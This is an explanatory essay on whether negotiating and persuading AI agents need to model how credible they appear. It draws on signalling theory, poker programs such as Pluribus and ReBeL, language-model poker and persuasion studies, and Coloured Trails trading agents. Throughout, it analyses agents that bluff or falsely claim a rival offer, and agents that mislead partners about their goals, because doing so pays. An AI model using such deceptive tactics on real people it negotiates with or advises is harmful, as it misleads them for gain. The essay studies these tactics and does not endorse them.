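# Must AI agents that bargain and persuade model how credible they appear?

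## What it means to model one's own credibility

In bargaining and persuasion, an agent's credibility is how far its counterpart (the person or program on the other side) believes what it says or implies. It depends on how the counterpart judges the agent's honesty, competence and intentions. Economists have studied credibility since the 1970s in models of signalling. Psychologists study it through theory of mind, the capacity to attribute beliefs, goals and intentions to others. AI researchers began studying it when they started to build agents that negotiate, bluff at games and try to change people's minds. They disagree about whether such an agent needs to model how credible it appears.

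Take a seller who owns an item worth 50 to her, so that 50 is her reservation price, the worst price she would accept before walking away. If she asks plainly, the buyer pays 70 and she gains 20. She could also claim, falsely, that a rival has offered more. Whether a rival exists is private information, a fact that one side has and the other lacks. If the buyer believes her, he pays 90. If he doesn't, he digs in and she gets 60. Let q be the probability that he believes her. The bluff then earns 40 with probability q and 10 the rest of the time:

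40q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 30q

That beats the honest 20 only when q is above 1/3.

The formula shows that the buyer's belief affects the result, and nobody disputes this. But it doesn't follow that the seller must represent that belief, in the sense of holding something that stands for q and consulting it. Many good throwers, for example, have never thought about air density, even though it affects where the ball lands.

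### Three ways to sell the item

Suppose a program does the selling thousands of times. Half of its buyers are in a hurry and believe the claim of a rival offer with probability 0.6. The other half are wary and believe it with probability 0.2.

The simplest program keeps a running average of what each move has earned. Honesty averages 20 and bluffing averages 22, because q averages 0.4 across the whole crowd. So the program bluffs to everybody, which earns more than always being honest. It does not store q. Its bluffing is a learned tactic, a pattern of behaviour that has worked before and that the agent produces without estimating how it appears to anyone.

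Such tactics can be surprisingly effective. *Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) analyses a game in which a sender sees which of two states holds and shows a receiver one of two signals, after which the receiver guesses the state. Both players decide by drawing coloured balls from urns, with a separate urn for each situation. After a correct guess, they return each drawn ball to its urn and add another of the same colour. The players have no beliefs about each other or anything else. Although the game also has poor equilibria, the urns converge on optimal signalling. Meaningful signals can therefore arise without any model of the listener, but the players in this game win and lose together, so neither has a reason to lie, and bluffing is harder to learn this way.

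A program with a credibility estimate estimates how much each buyer believes it. When a buyer asks for the rival's name, the program sets q at 0.2, calculates that a bluff would earn 16, and sells honestly for a gain of 20. When a buyer keeps looking at the clock, it sets q at 0.6 and bluffs for an expected 28. Across all buyers it averages 24, two more than the program that always bluffs. It can discard each estimate once the sale closes.

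A persistent self-image represents how people generally see the agent. The agent carries it from one encounter to the next and uses it to choose its behaviour. An agent that several buyers have caught out might start at q = 0.2 with the next stranger. Starting low makes sense if buyers talk to one another or come back, as in reputation models, or if something stable about the agent, such as prose that sounds machine-written, makes most people wary. If every buyer is new and has heard nothing about the agent, the earlier incidents are noise, and an agent that takes them into account will be too timid.

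### Beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is about the counterpart's own situation, such as the buyer wanting a low price or having to be home by six. A second-order belief is about what the counterpart believes, including what it believes about the agent. The estimate of q is second-order, as is "the buyer thinks I am lying".

Work on theory of mind counts orders a little differently, by the number of nested attributions. *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) defines the usual levels. An order-zero agent treats its partner as part of the environment. An order-one agent predicts its partner's action by assuming the partner is order zero, and an order-two agent assumes the partner is making an order-one prediction about it. By this count, "he believes there is a rival" takes one attribution, while "he thinks I mean to deceive him" takes two. Two papers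 can therefore describe a bluff the same way but assign it different orders.

Even an order-zero seller can usefully track the share of buyers who pay 90 after hearing the claim. The example assumes that this share equals q, but in general the two can differ, because a buyer may believe the claim and not have 90, or disbelieve it and pay anyway to end the haggling. An agent that stores only this share has information about buyers' behaviour but not about its own credibility, so when the share falls, it can't tell whether to offer proof or lower the price.

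Credibility also depends on honesty, competence and intentions. A buyer may doubt the seller's honesty but not her competence, if he thinks she knows whether a rival has made an offer but would lie about it. He may trust her honesty but doubt her competence, if he suspects she has mistaken an idle enquiry for an offer. Or he may accept that the offer is real and that she has understood it, but doubt her intentions, because he doesn't think she would sell to that rival tonight. Suppose he assigns a probability of 0.9 to her being sincere, 0.9 to her having read the offer correctly if she is sincere, and 0.4 to her going through with the sale if both are true. The product is about 0.32, just short of the third that the bluff needs. Complete confidence in her sincerity would raise it only to 0.36, while doubling his confidence in her intentions would raise it to 0.65. An agent that tracks only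 the overall probability, q, can decide whether to bluff but can't tell which of these doubts to address.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The rival-offer claim is cheap talk because it has no direct effect on payoffs, it binds nobody, and the buyer cannot verify it. Such talk can still matter, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, because people respond to it and their responses affect payoffs. In their example, Sally knows her own ability and tells an employer about it. If she would enjoy the demanding job only if she is able, she wants the employer to believe the truth, so she tells it and the employer can rely on her. If the demanding job simply pays better, she wants the employer to think she is able whether or not she is, so her claim conveys nothing.

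The seller is in Sally's second position. She would like the buyer to believe in a rival whether or not there is one. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, states the general result for his students at MIT: when the sender always wants the same response, no equilibrium is informative. (An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies, with matching beliefs, from which neither side gains by departing.)

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes the case between full trust and none. Suppose the sender wants the receiver to overestimate some quantity by a known amount b. If the receiver discounts every claim by a fixed amount, the sender adds that amount back, so precise claims aren't credible. In equilibrium, the sender can still credibly report which of several intervals contains the truth, because the intervals are wide enough that claiming the next one up would exaggerate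 more than the sender wants. With a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1, standard quadratic payoffs and b = 1/20, the most informative equilibrium has three intervals, with breaks at 2/15 and 7/15. As b grows, fewer messages are usable, until talk conveys no information.

People are more trusting than this theory predicts. It implies that q for the false rival should settle wherever the buyer's suspicions stood before the seller spoke. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less, and question one another less, than game theory predicts. Listeners start with the literal meaning and then test it against motive, asking, "Why would she want me to think that?" In a real negotiation, q therefore depends on the particular buyer, and an agent can't derive it from theory alone but has to learn it from experience or infer it.

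A costly signal persuades because it would cost more to send if it were false. The classic case is schooling, which Spence (1981), in *Signaling, Screening, and Information*, treats as a stand-in for ability that employers cannot see when they hire. Suppose an able worker is worth 10 to an employer and an unable one nothing, and each unit of schooling costs the able worker 1 and the unable worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with at least s units, the unable worker stays away once 2s reaches 10, and the able worker still enrols as long as s is no more than 10. Any requirement from 5 to 10 units therefore separates the two. A seller who says she has another buyer could send a costly signal by walking out of the shop, since she loses little if that buyer exists but may lose the sale if not.

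Costly signals give some reason to doubt that a signaller needs a model of its audience. A gazelle that leaps high when it spots a predator shows that it is fit, since a sick one couldn't do it, and the predator tends to give up. The difficulty of the leap makes it convincing, regardless of what the gazelle understands about predators. Cheap talk has no such difficulty to make it convincing, so the case for a credibility estimate is strongest there.

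### The argument for necessity, and the reply

The argument that a bargaining or persuading agent must model its own credibility runs as follows.

1. The agent's payoff depends on what the counterpart believes about the agent.
2. Choosing well therefore means predicting that belief.
3. Predicting the belief means representing it.

So any agent that chooses well represents how far the counterpart believes it.

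Versions of this claim are common. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) holds that an agent which intentionally induces false beliefs must understand that others can have them. *Belief Without Behavior* (2026), on vision-language models, builds the point into its experimental conditions, where an order-zero agent cannot deceive because deception "requires representing and manipulating the other agent's beliefs". Both claims concern deliberate deception, for which they are nearly true by definition. They don't cover the program with two running averages, which regularly creates false beliefs without intending to.

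The reply grants that payoffs depend on beliefs but denies that an agent must therefore predict or represent those beliefs, at least for agents whose behaviour comes from training or from a computed equilibrium. An agent that relies on the running averages can choose well without predicting what any buyer thinks. An agent playing an equilibrium strategy need not learn anything about its opponent at all. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who picks at random expects to break even against every possible opponent, and a poker program's bluffing frequency can rest on the same kind of guarantee. Prediction need not involve representing beliefs either, since a statistical model fitted to human play can capture the effects of people's beliefs without having any variable for them. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) describes such a model for the negotiation game Coloured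 Trails. It performs about as well as an earlier model with explicit theory of mind.

A defender of the argument can say that the modelling happened earlier, in the training data or in the designer's head, and that it will run out when conditions change. There is a theorem that points this way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that pursues any goal made of up to n sub-goals and succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that its choices alone determine the probability P of every transition in its environment, with an error of at most

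√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

An observer can estimate an event's probability from an agent's behaviour by setting the agent either-or goals and watching which branch it takes. For an event with even odds and a flawless agent that can handle 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. The seller example works in a similar way if the honest price varies from sale to sale. A seller who always makes the better move will switch from bluffing to honesty when the honest price passes 60 + 30q, so an observer who sees the switch happen at 75 can infer that q is 0.5. The varying prices serve the same purpose as the long chains of sub-goals in the theorem. If an agent is competent over enough different problems, an observer can work out the number from its choices, even if the number appears nowhere in its code.

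This is the best formal support for the necessity view, but it has several limits. If a seller only faces the original prices, its behaviour reveals only whether q is above or below 1/3. Similarly, Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of agents that care only about the next step gives no useful bound on the transition probabilities. The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything, whereas a buyer's belief is hidden. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result towards partial observability. The original theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not whether the agent uses it. The most serious problem here is that the recovered probabilities are of the form "the buyer pays 90 after hearing the claim", which is just the response rate. An agent could encode that rate perfectly and still have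 no concept of a buyer who thinks it is a liar.

The result improves on the older "good regulator theorem", which people often quote as proof that anything able to control a system must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that the older theorem counts a fixed rule as a model even if the rule prescribes the same action in every state. By that standard, a seller's rule of always bluffing would count as a model of the buyer.

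### Needing it and gaining from it

Most of the evidence bears on whether modelling other players helps an agent do better, rather than on whether an agent needs it to succeed. In rock–paper–scissors, a player who chooses at random can only break even on average, but one who models an opponent's habits can win. In *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013) ran simulated agents with different orders of theory of mind against each other in four competitive games. First- and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, and a third order added little. In *Theory of Mind and Optimistic Beliefs Emerge in a Sequential Dilemma*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2026) let strategies with and without theory of mind compete in an evolving population. Those with it prevailed, provided the agents were imperfectly rational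 and uncertain about higher future gains.

Gurney (2026), in *A Causal Model of Theory of Mind in Conflict for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that very simple automata, which move between a few states by fixed rules, evolve conflict and cooperation without anything resembling theory of mind. He concludes that the useful question is when modelling another mind helps. He argues that it can help only when the two sides know different things.

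Modeling one's own credibility can also backfire. If the program that sorts buyers into hurried and wary classifies each one correctly with probability a, its average gain is 18 + 6a, which beats the indiscriminate bluffer's 22 only if a is above 2/3. If a buyer who sees through the bluff walks away and the seller gains nothing, selling honestly to everyone becomes the best fixed policy, at 20. The sorting program then averages 14 + 8a, so it has to be right more than three times in four to do better. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, found this pattern in three cooperative tasks, including the card game Hanabi. Below a certain accuracy, acting on inferences about teammates did worse than a policy that made none, and the accuracy needed to break even rose as wrong actions became more harmful. Bargaining counterparts often have a motive to mislead, which these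 teammates lacked, and that can only make accuracy harder to reach.

### What an experiment can settle

One clear case of an agent persuading without a model of its own credibility would refute strict necessity. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) comes close to providing one. A persuader had to steer a target towards one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to disclose, and in the hard condition it had to find out what the target knew and valued. When the target was a bot that moved only for relevant facts, o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025, succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. o3 asked less than the humans and disclosed about twice as many facts. When the targets were people, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%, though o3's lead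 was statistically significant only when the experimenters showed the persuader the target's mental states. So o3 persuaded people without the planning needed to persuade the bot. However, the experiment tested how persuaders modelled the target's knowledge and values, not their own credibility. Moore and colleagues add that o3's failure with the bot could also reflect weak multi-step planning or poor working memory.

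An ablation removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. It measures the advantage that component gave one agent in one task, and another agent might have managed without it by other means. A null result also needs careful interpretation, because it may only show that the task made little use of the component. Gurney recalls a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, that built AI coaches with theory of mind for search-and-rescue teams. The teams could do the task well without much social interaction, so removing the coaches' theory of mind would have made little difference.

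Behaviour alone cannot show which representation lies behind it. The seller with a credibility estimate averages 24, but so does a program with the rule "bluff unless the buyer asks a question", if wary buyers ask questions and hurried ones don't. That rule is a learned tactic with one more condition. Researchers have argued over the same problem in animals for decades, and de Weerd and colleagues describe critics who say that an animal that seems to read minds may have learned the behaviour from experience. Gurney recounts a similar case in humans. People respond faster when their view of a scene matches an avatar's, which looked like automatic perspective-taking until experimenters replaced the avatar with an arrow and got the same effect.

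Language models are especially hard to test because their training data includes the tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that one positive result on a false-belief story is weak evidence of theory of mind, since such stories and their answers are all over the internet. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) addresses this with a game in which a model must act on what it and others know instead of describing it. A model can't pass by reciting memorized answers, but it could still pass by using a tactic it learned in training.

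In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested how well language models represent a negotiating partner. They had models conduct 160 negotiations over five issues each, froze the transcripts, and then questioned a model about them while changing one thing at a time. The negotiations were fluent, and 96.2% ended in agreement, but in 76.6% of deals the agents missed the best outcome on the one issue where both sides wanted the same thing. Giving the questioned model a different payoff sheet, with the partner's words and offers unchanged, changed its accuracy about the partner's top priority by 15 percentage points, so it was partly reading its own preferences into the other side.

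When asked which issue its partner believed mattered most to it, the model matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. Li and colleagues prefer a simpler explanation for this than a fairly accurate second-order belief: both answers are drawn from the conversation, which each side can read. The probes did not ask whether the partner thought the model was telling the truth.

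## Poker programs and the arithmetic of bluffing

Poker programs test the necessity argument more directly than negotiating language models do. Their designers have published how they work, so anyone can list what a program stores when it bluffs. The programs also bluff well enough to have beaten elite professionals, first in two-player games and then, in 2019, in six-player games.

### The balanced bluff

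Suppose Anna and Ben have one round of betting left, and the pot, the money already on the table, is 1. Anna's hand is equally likely to be a sure winner or a sure loser, and only she knows which. She can check, and the players compare hands, or she can bet 1. If she bets, Ben can fold and give up the pot, or he can call, matching her bet to see her hand.

Anna always bets her winning hands. Let b be the share of all her bets that are bluffs. Calling wins Ben 2 (the pot and her bet) when she is bluffing and costs him 1 when she isn't, while folding earns him 0. The two choices are equally good when

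2b = 1 − b

which gives b = 1/3. If Anna bluffs less than that, Ben should always fold, and if she bluffs more, he should always call. Since winning and losing hands are equally common, she gets to one third by bluffing with half of her losing hands. Her average earnings per deal are then:

| Anna's policy | Ben always folds | Ben always calls |
|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Bluffs with half her losing hands | 0.75 | 0.75 |
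| Bluffs with all her losing hands | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Anna can ignore what Ben believes, because the balanced policy earns 0.75 whatever he does, whereas the seller with the imaginary rival had to know how likely the buyer was to believe her. The right share of bluffs depends on the size of the bet. For a bet of s into a pot of 1, it is s/(1 + 2s), so one in four half-pot bets should be a bluff, as should two in five bets of twice the pot.

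Anna's bluffs earn nothing by themselves. Ben's balanced policy is to call half the time, and against it a losing hand averages 0 whether she bets or checks. Bluffing instead raises what she earns from her winning hands, which average 1.5 when Ben calls half of her bets but only 1 when he always folds because he knows she never bluffs. What she should do with a winning hand therefore depends on what she would have done with a losing one. Before she looks at her cards, she has to decide what a bet will imply about her hand, and then keep to that whatever she finds.

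A chess program can look ahead by valuing a move according to the position it leads to. This method fails in games with hidden information because the value of an action can depend on how often the player chooses it, as Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues point out in *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020). They give the example of a version of rock–paper–scissors in which the stakes double whenever somebody plays scissors. The best policy is 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, but against an opponent who plays that way every choice is worth 0, so a program that looks one move ahead can't find those percentages.

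### How bluffing emerges from self-play

Programs find these percentages with counterfactual regret minimisation, a method introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information* (Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, 2007). The program plays against itself repeatedly. A "situation" is everything one player can see, which is that player's own cards and the betting so far.

1. At the start, the program chooses at random in every situation.
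2. After each round, it works out for every situation how much more each action would have earned there than its current mix of actions did. It weights this difference by the probability that chance and the other player would bring the game to that situation. The result is the action's counterfactual regret.
3. It adds the regret to a running total R for that action in that situation.
4. In the next round it chooses each action with a probability proportional to its total, counting negative totals as zero: p(a) = R⁺(a) / ΣR⁺. If no total is positive, it chooses at random again.
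5. At the end it keeps the average of all the strategies it has used, and discards the last one.

Zinkevich and colleagues rely on a known result for two-player zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players' average regret is below ε, neither can gain more than 2ε by departing from their average strategy. They prove that under their method average regret falls towards zero at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

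With this method, Anna and Ben both act at random in the first round, so half of the bets are bluffs and calling is profitable. Ben therefore calls everything in the second round. Bluffing now loses 1 every time, so Anna stops bluffing in the third. Ben keeps calling in that round and loses to her winning hands. He cuts his calls to a quarter in the fourth round and folds everything from the fifth. A bluff would then win the pot every time, so the total for bluffing climbs back above zero, and in the seventh round Anna bets two thirds of her losing hands. The swings continue, but their average play approaches Anna bluffing with half of her losing hands and Ben calling half the time. The program bluffs without being told to deceive, because it keeps a tally of what betting a losing hand would have earned.

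Zinkevich and colleagues applied this method to two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has nearly 10¹⁸ states. They grouped similar hands, which reduced this to about 10¹², and ran the method for two billion rounds in under 14 days on four processors. Even a perfect opponent could have won only about two thousandths of a small bet per hand against the resulting strategy within the simplified game.

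### Pluribus and its matches

Pluribus, which Brown and Sandholm (2019) built for six-player no-limit hold'em, combines self-play with planning during the game. Eight days of self-play on one server, costing about $144 in cloud computing, produced a rough strategy for the whole game. Pluribus follows this stored strategy in the first of the four betting rounds, then searches for a better one for the current situation in later rounds.

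During the search, the program tracks how likely it would have been to reach this point with each hand it could hold. It then works out how it would act with every one of those hands, balancing the actions so that its bets don't reveal which hand it has. After that, it looks up the action for its real hand. It is following Anna's rule of deciding before looking, but making the decision anew during play.

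Brown and Sandholm tested Pluribus in two formats against professionals who had each won more than $1 million at poker. In the first format, five humans from a pool of thirteen played against one copy of Pluribus for 10,000 hands over 12 days and shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand) per hundred hands, with a standard error of 2.5. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) gives a strong professional's usual win rate as around 5. In the second format, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies, and Pluribus won 3.2 per hundred, with a standard error of 1.5. Both results are statistically significant, but Ferguson's loss on its own is not.

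Pluribus played a fixed strategy that did not adapt to its opponents, and it had no information about who they were. In the five-human matches, each player kept the same alias throughout so that the others could study that player's habits, but the humans still did not beat Pluribus over twelve days of play.

A player who doesn't adapt to an opponent can miss out on winnings. If Ben folds 80% of the time, balanced play still earns Anna 0.75 a deal, while bluffing with every losing hand earns 0.90, so she would gain 0.15 a deal if she could estimate his credulity. But if she is wrong, or if Ben notices and starts to call everything, constant bluffing earns her only 0.50. Brown and Sandholm give much the same reasons for leaving adaptation out. Departing from equilibrium gives opponents a chance to exploit the departure, and outside small games the existing methods needed too many hands to learn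 an opponent's weaknesses.

### What an observer would believe

ReBeL, the program that Brown and colleagues built the following year, makes the observer explicit. They explain the idea with a simplified game in which each player gets one card from a deck of 52 and can fold, call or raise. In a second version of the game, the players can't see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the player's real card. Everyone hears the announcement and sees the action, so they can all use Bayes' rule to update the probability that the player holds each card. The state of the game, which Brown and colleagues call a public belief state, then consists of the public betting and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. They argue that the game with the referee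 is strategically identical to the original, provided that everyone knows everyone's strategy.

ReBeL learns the value of such states through self-play and searches from them during a hand. It beat the professional Dong Kim by 16.5 big blinds per hundred hands over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 6.9. Kim had done better than any other professional against Libratus, an earlier program.

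In Anna's game, an outside observer who knows her policy starts with a probability of 1/2 that she has a winning hand. The observer raises this to 2/3 if she bets and lowers it to 0 if she checks. If Anna were built like ReBeL and had just bluffed, she would know that her hand was a loser, but she would also store the observer's estimate of 2/3. If another round of betting followed, she would plan from that estimate.

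This can reasonably be called a model of how the program looks to an observer. The 2/3 is a probability that someone else should assign to a fact about Anna. It differs from what she knows to be true, and her next move depends on it, so it has the form of a second-order belief. It also measures a kind of credibility, because a bet in this game is credible to the extent that it is likely to have a winning hand behind it.

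ReBeL's public belief state contains the probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows the program's strategy exactly, would assign to the players' hidden cards. It does not estimate how far a particular opponent believes the program. If Kim had decided that ReBeL was a reckless bluffer, the probabilities for ReBeL's own cards would not have changed. The public belief state also leaves out honesty, competence and intentions. Those matter to observers who are unsure what sort of player they are facing, but under the assumption that all strategies are common knowledge, only the cards are uncertain. When the hand ends, the program discards the distribution and starts the next deal with fresh odds. ReBeL therefore represents how its actions look only as evidence about its cards, and only within a single hand.

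### A table that stores only actions

A program playing from a finished strategy table needs less than that. It finds the row for its cards and the betting so far, reads an entry such as "bet 50%, check 50%", and draws a random number to choose between them. Pluribus normally plays its whole first betting round this way. Slumbot, which won the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, in 2018, computed its entire strategy in advance.

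Anyone who had such a table could calculate the 2/3 by Bayes' rule, in line with the theorem of Richens and colleagues about recovering a model from an agent's choices, but the program itself never makes the calculation. Pluribus and ReBeL have to make it because they revise their plans during the hand, and a good plan for the rest of the hand depends on which cards a player would have held to reach this point. A program can therefore bluff without modeling the observer's view, but it needs that view to plan during play.

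The defence that the modelling happened earlier, in training, is half true of such a table. To calculate Ben's regret for calling, the method weights each of Anna's possible hands by how often she would have bet it, which amounts to tracking how likely she is to be bluffing. But Anna's regrets depend only on how often Ben calls, so the half of the program that learns to bluff never estimates what Ben believes. It uses his response rate, as the seller with two running averages did.

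Planning during play seems to produce better poker. Provost and colleagues report that GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that computes its strategy in real time, beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per hundred over 150,000 hands, and ReBeL beat Slumbot by 4.5. Neither match isolates the effect of planning, because Slumbot's table also covers only a limited choice of bets, which alone might explain much of the gap.

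### Language models at the table

Poker research in 2025 and 2026 has largely moved on from programs like Pluribus and ReBeL to language models, which have no computed strategy and must bluff from general knowledge. Early results were poor. OpenAI's o3 won a five-day tournament among nine chatbots in 2025, but TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* noted that most of them struggled with bluffing. In Liar's Poker, a bidding game about hidden digits, *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) found that two OpenAI models bid by calculating probabilities, generally as if nobody was bluffing.

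Provost and colleagues had 14 versions of language models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, and all of them lost. GPT-5.3 did best, losing 16 big blinds per hundred hands, compared with 136 for the much older GPT-4 and 65 for a program that folds whenever it can. The models appeared to reason about the hand they had and not about all the hands they might have. For instance, when an opponent opened the betting, GPT-5.3 reraised only with its very best cards and never as a bluff, so an attentive opponent could tell from a reraise that its hand was strong.

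The benchmark doesn't penalize models for this, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adjust to its opponents. If Ben calls half the time no matter what Anna does, she earns 0.75 whether she never bluffs or bluffs at the balanced rate. Slumbot lost to GTO Wizard AI by 19.4, more than GPT-5.3 did, but that doesn't mean GPT-5.3 bluffs better. Slumbot might well do better than GPT-5.3 against an opponent that looked for patterns.

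Much of the shortfall seems to come from applying poker knowledge badly. In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) wrote a library of expert rules and had software insert the relevant ones into the prompt at each decision. With these rules, GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 big blinds per hundred hands to 5.7, and those of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 20.4 to 8.0. The rules cover matters such as which hands to bluff with and what an opponent's betting implies about their cards. They don't depend on what the particular opponent thinks of the model. Tactics that humans had learned and written down were enough to remove more than half of each model's losses.

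Other experiments let models study their opponents. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran 900,000 two-player hands among ten models. Each model could read the record of up to 99 earlier hands against the same opponent, with both players' cards revealed. GPT-5.2 came first, beating all nine others. But no model played without the record, so the ranking can't show how much of GPT-5.2's success came from reading opponents.

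In *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 played 100 hands of poker per session, with or without a memory file for notes between hands. Some of the notes are clearly credibility estimates, such as "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through." Bluffs based on a model of the opponent occurred in 18% of hands when agents had both the file and strategy advice, in 12% when they had only the file, and never without the file. Simple bluffs occurred in every condition, in 14 to 25% of hands.

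The zero is weak evidence, because the coding of opponent models relied on notes, which the agents without memory were not allowed to write. It is also unclear whether the notes were accurate, since the agents' labels for one another pointed in the right direction 55% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. The finding about simple bluffs still holds, because the agents without memory kept bluffing with no record of how others saw them.

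*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) compared ten pairs of short sessions for each of three models and found no consistent effect from carrying notes from one session to the next. GPT-5.4 did better with notes from an earlier tournament, while Kimi K2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Players' aliases lasted only one session, so a model could learn at most general lessons from old notes, not what a particular opponent thought of it. None of these tests includes a model released after May 2026, so the win rates may already be out of date.

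### Where the guarantee stops

Anna can ignore Ben's beliefs because the game has two players and whatever one wins the other loses. The guarantee disappears with more players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a game in which everyone picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, but players who each work out a different one will not end up evenly spaced. Pluribus also had no guarantee in six-player poker, so its results there are evidence about poker in particular.

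Bargaining has the same problem, even with only two people. If the seller's reservation price is 50 and the buyer's is 90, a sale at any price in between can be an equilibrium. If the seller holds out for 80 and the buyer holds out for 60, each is following a strategy from a different equilibrium, and there is no sale. The seller can't protect herself by balancing her claims, because her result depends on which equilibrium the buyer has in mind.

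Poker also has a fixed list of moves and a way to settle doubts. Ben can pay 1 to see Anna's hand, but the buyer who hears about a rival offer can't pay to see the rival. The buyer can also respond in ways no designer has listed, such as asking what the rival does for a living, and a strategy table has no row for those responses.

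## Simulated traders that reason about what a partner believes of them

The negotiation game Coloured Trails has a fixed list of moves, as poker does, but both players can gain. In *Negotiating with other minds*, de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015) had agents with different orders of theory of mind play it against each other. They built the agents from explicit equations, so we know exactly what each one represents.

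Two players start on the centre tile of a 5 by 5 board, whose tiles come in five colours. Each player has four random coloured chips and a secret goal, which is one of the 12 tiles at least three steps from the centre. To step onto a tile, a player hands in a chip of the same colour. Players earn 100 points for each step towards the goal, another 500 for reaching it, and 50 for every chip left over.

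Before moving, the players bargain over their eight chips. One proposes a new division, and the other can accept it, make a counteroffer or withdraw, in which case both keep what they have. There is no deadline, but each player loses a point every round. A chip that completes a player's route is worth 600 points to that player and perhaps only 50 to the other, so there are often trades that help both. Spare chips are also worth points, so each player wants to give away as few as possible.

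### One trade at three orders

De Weerd and colleagues illustrate their agents with a trader that can take two steps but gets stuck one step short of its goal, with two grey chips it can't use. Its position is worth 300 points. It needs a white chip, and its partner has three. Trading two greys for one white would raise its score to 800, and trading one grey for two whites would raise it to 900.

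An order-zero agent has no notion that its partner wants anything. For each offer, it estimates the probability b that the partner will accept, and it chooses the offer with the highest expected score:

b × (score if the partner accepts) + (1 − b) × (present score)

At the start of a game, b is how often partners have accepted offers of the same size, whatever the colours of the chips. Suppose they have accepted 88% of offers that gave them two chips for one, but 40% of offers that gave them one chip for two. The generous offer is then worth 0.88 × 800 + 0.12 × 300 = 740 and the greedy one 540, so the agent offers two grey chips for a white one.

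Suppose the partner refuses and asks for the trader's black chip in exchange for a grey. The order-zero agent then lowers b for every offer that would leave the partner with fewer chips of some colour than it has just asked for, multiplying b by (1 − λ) for each such colour. Here λ is the agent's learning speed, between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.2, this step alone cuts b by 36% for the agent's first offer, which would leave the partner short of both white and black. It cuts b by 20% for an offer of two greys and the black chip for two whites, which would leave the partner short only of white. The agent therefore shifts towards offering the black chip, without modelling why its partner might want it.

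An order-one agent considers an offer from its partner's position, working out how it would change the partner's score for each goal the partner might have. Giving two greys and a black for two whites would also bring the trader 800 points. If the partner's goal is the bottom-left corner, that offer would earn the partner 200, compared with 50 for the simpler one. The partner would prefer the simpler offer only if its goal were at the far bottom right, so before hearing anything from its partner, the order-one agent favours the offer that includes the black chip.

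The order-one agent also infers its partner's goal from the offers it receives. It rules out any goal for which the requested swap would not help the partner. The bottom-left corner remains possible, since the requested swap would earn the partner 50 points there. But the agent considers that corner unlikely, because swapping a white for the black would have earned the partner 150. It considers the bottom-right corner much more likely, because the requested swap would earn the partner 600 there.

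An order-two agent allows that its partner may be drawing conclusions in the same way. Before making an offer, it works out what the partner would infer about the agent's goal from that offer. In the example, one possible offer would rule out five of the 12 goals and another would rule out only two. Offering to give up a chip suggests that the agent can manage without it, which helps the partner propose something acceptable. The order-two agent can benefit from this even if it knows nothing about its partner's goal. It can also mislead its partner with offers that suit a different goal, exaggerating the value of the chips it has and playing down its need for others.

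All three agents might offer the black chip, so an observer could not tell from that offer alone which agent had made it. Even the order-one agent has a second-order belief, because it models its partner's estimate of which offers the agent will accept. The order-two agent also models what its partner believes about the agent's goal.

Each agent starts a game at its highest order of theory of mind and relies more on lower-order predictions if the partner doesn't behave as expected. Agents usually lose confidence in theory of mind at first, because they don't yet know the partner's goal, and regain it as offers come in.

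### Who gains from which partner

After 200 practice games, each pair of agents played ten runs of 1,000 games, with a new board every time. De Weerd and colleagues left out games in which either player could reach its goal without trading. They varied the agents' learning speeds and who made the first offer, and measured how many points bargaining added to each score.

Pairs of order-zero agents did surprisingly well when both had a learning speed of around 0.2, gaining more than 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 rounds. But an order-zero agent usually gains more by adjusting its offers more slowly, because its partner then makes more of the concessions. If neither agent ever adjusts, each repeats its first offer and there is no trade. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, and argue that natural selection would push order-zero agents towards stubbornness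 and negotiations would break down. They infer this from the scores at different learning speeds, not from an evolving population.

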